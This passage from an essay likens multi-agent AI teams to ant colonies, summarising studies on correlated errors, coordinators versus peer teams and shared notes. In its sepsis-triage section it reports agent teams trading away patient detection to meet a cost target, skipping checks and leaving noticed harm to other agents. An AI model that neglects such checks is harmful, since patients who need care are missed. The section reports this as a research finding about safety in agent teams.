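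Mixing different models in a team helps less than you might hope. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors were correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Yet in more than 18,000 comparisons, no mixed team was significantly better than the best team made of copies of one model. *Multi-agent Scaling* does report a mixed team that was more accurate than its best member alone. Perhaps mixing works only when the models are about equally good, because a weak model can add more error than it cancels.

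Giving agents different role prompts doesn't reliably lead them to make different errors. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared an "advocate", a "domain expert" and a "skeptic" on six data sets. The advocate's and the expert's errors had correlations of 0.67 to 0.93. The correlation between the skeptic's errors and the advocate's was 0.98 on one data set and 0.29 on another.

Copies of a better model make fewer mistakes, but they are still often wrong at the same time. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had three copies of a model observe a teammate and infer something hidden about it, such as which convention it was following. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4%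 to 0.15%.

Shared errors can also help. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20% of the time. If the team needs only one of them to be correct, it fails 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% when they always err together. If it needs both to be correct, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with shared ones. Copies are therefore poorly suited to checking one another, but can work well for a job in which every part has to be right.

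Copies of a model can also waste effort by making the same correct inference. In the final round of the server experiment, nine jobs remained, of which server A could complete six and server B two. With four of the five models, the agents sent nearly every job to A once they saw proof that it worked, so they completed about six jobs and left B mostly idle. If each agent had independently chosen A about 74% of the time, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

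Ezaki and colleagues then put a number between 0 and 1 in each prompt without saying what it was for. Using the same set of numbers in both cases, they gave the nine members of a group either one shared number or a different number each.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
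| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

For Sol and Gemini, the overall share of requests to each server hardly changed between the last two columns, but the requests were better spread within each group. Haiku agents chose A whatever number they had, so a small difference in input can lead copies of some models to choose differently while having no effect on others.

People in the road game behaved more like a colony with varied thresholds. Some kept to the advertised road and others avoided it, and these habits were stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two halves of a session under the warning. The copies of the GPT model had only small differences, which barely lasted (0.23). Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes under the same warning. Ezaki and colleagues ran the human and AI groups at different times and with different incentives, and they did not test whether the stable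 habits caused the balance.

### Workers that can read the whole plan

Ants have little choice but to work from local information. According to Moffett, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Ant colonies*, a typical ant has about 250,000 neurons and performs some twenty kinds of act. They add that even an ant that could perceive the whole colony could not use that information to give useful orders. A language-model agent can read every request, compare them and write a plan, so a team of agents may not need local rules.

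Paliskara and colleagues tested this by comparing a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each agent served one user and could message the others. The first two rows of the table give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The last row gives the clinic's success rate when information about a patient arrived in several calls.

| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
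|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a product | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

Coordinators also honoured special requests in food orders and bookings about twice as often as teams did. In the code queue, coordinators nearly always dealt with the most valuable changes first. Teams put the more valuable change first in only 19 to 49% of pairs, whereas a random order would do so in about half.

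When teams shared the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the scenarios also differed. Idle workers are common in colonies too, but an idle ant can still pass on her genes through her nestmates' work, whereas an idle agent leaves its own user's jobs undone.

Having a coordinator did not always improve the agents' results. When Paliskara and colleagues told Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority for the code queue, the agents did about as well without a leader as with one. Each agent could follow a simple shared rule, as ants do, but the rule had to come from someone who could see the whole queue.

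The clinic results also give some support to stigmergy. The agents shared a calendar and patient notes, where they could leave information for one another without sending messages. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. In the computing task, which had no such notes, Opus 5 teams without messages reached only 7% of the best possible value. An entomologist might have predicted this result, although the two settings differ in many other ways.

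### A problem outside everyone's job

In the threshold model, a neglected need grows until some worker responds. Srinivasan and colleagues showed that a team of agents can keep neglecting a need even when all its members share the same goal.

Researchers asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so it would have to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445. The researchers could therefore see how much safety the single agent and the team each gave up to save money.

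In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A safety test of a single agent, or of a team on a different task, would have been a poor guide to how the team would do on the sepsis task.

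Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

That analysis can't prove what caused the gap. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

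A colony can fail in a similar way. Florida carpenter ants stopped moving their brood when the usual carriers were gone, although plenty of other workers remained. In the threshold model's terms, a coding agent that never ran the whole program never encountered the stimulus to act, and one that did see the harm often treated it as another agent's job.

The remedy has no counterpart in an ant colony. Teams came closest to the single agent when the manager wrote a safety document for everyone and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, and neither did a group chat or mutual review. Moffett and colleagues describe "elite" ants that start urgent jobs and prompt others to join, but no ant has authority over another's work.

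Naming a lead agent seems most useful when no agent is looking after the whole job. It can't help much if the information hasn't reached the agent that acts. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed food orders and bookings with Opus 5, 47.4% succeeded when only a leader could check out, hardly more than the 45.5% that succeeded on a plain rerun. With a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

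Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and they used the single agent's behaviour as the standard. A single agent could itself be careless, and a team that matched it would then be no safer.

### Colony survival and a user's purpose

Over millions of years, natural selection has favoured colonies that start more new colonies. Moffett and colleagues repeat Oster and Wilson's image of the colony as a factory inside a fortress, which exists to produce the next generation of colonies. Its workers are expendable. A clinic exists to serve each patient, so a scheduling system that books most patients efficiently has still failed the ones it misses.

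Colonies can also tolerate mistakes that a user of an AI system can't. Moffett and colleagues point out that ants straying from a trail sometimes find new food, and that another ant will probably correct a badly placed piece of building material. If an AI agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the user may not get the money back. Copying the ants' tolerance of error makes sense only where a mistake does little harm and someone can undo it.

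Insect colonies have evolved through droughts, attacks by enemies and rare disasters that engineers might not think to simulate. An arrangement that looks wasteful, such as a large pool of idle workers, may be insurance against one of these events. It may also be left over from earlier conditions, because natural selection can only modify what already exists, whereas a designer can start again. You can't tell which from the arrangement alone, so its long history justifies testing it in an AI system but not copying it untested.

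### Testing a borrowed idea

The best defence of the analogy is that it can suggest good experiments even where the parts don't match. Moffett and colleagues argue that unexpected ideas often come from finding similarities between things people usually consider different. They give Wikipedia as an example of stigmergy, since its contributors build on what others have left.

Colonies also show which conditions an idea depends on. For example, a colony's gradual response depends on its workers having different thresholds, which suggests giving copies of a model different inputs. Doing so helped Sol and Gemini share out the servers. Economists could have reached the same idea from the theory of congestion, which Ezaki and colleagues drew on. Only tests on AI systems can show that an idea works in them, whatever inspired it.

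Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring a team's gain as

Γ = (the team's score) / (the best score of a single agent with the same total budget).

A value above 1 means the team did better than the extra computing alone would explain. But the ratio depends on how you score the task. If a team gets 90% of answers right and a single agent 80%, Γ is only 1.125, although the team makes half as many errors. Γ also doesn't show which feature of the team caused the improvement, so Fan and colleagues recommend changing one factor at a time.

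To test a borrowed principle, researchers therefore also need a team that lacks it but is otherwise the same. The server experiment is a good model because its two arrangements used the same prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped them. A test of varied thresholds could do the same. Each agent would have one of nine limits and take a job when the queue grew longer than that limit. In one arrangement, each of 27 groups would contain nine agents with nine different limits. In the other, the nine agents in each group would share a limit, with three groups for each limit. Both arrangements would use every limit 27 times, so any difference in results would come from the variety within groups and not from the agents' average readiness.

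The test should also include disruptions that colonies supposedly handle well. Halfway through, the researchers could remove the busiest agents or change the mix of jobs, then measure how long the team took to recover. They would need to try several models, since the same change helped Sol and did nothing for Haiku. They would also need to report the worst runs as well as the average.

They should also compare the team with an ordinary scheduling program that has the same information, as Ezaki and colleagues suggest for a coordinating AI. Beating a team of identical agents would show that variety helps, but if the scheduler finished as many jobs as the team and recovered as quickly, a designer would have little reason to use the ants' method.
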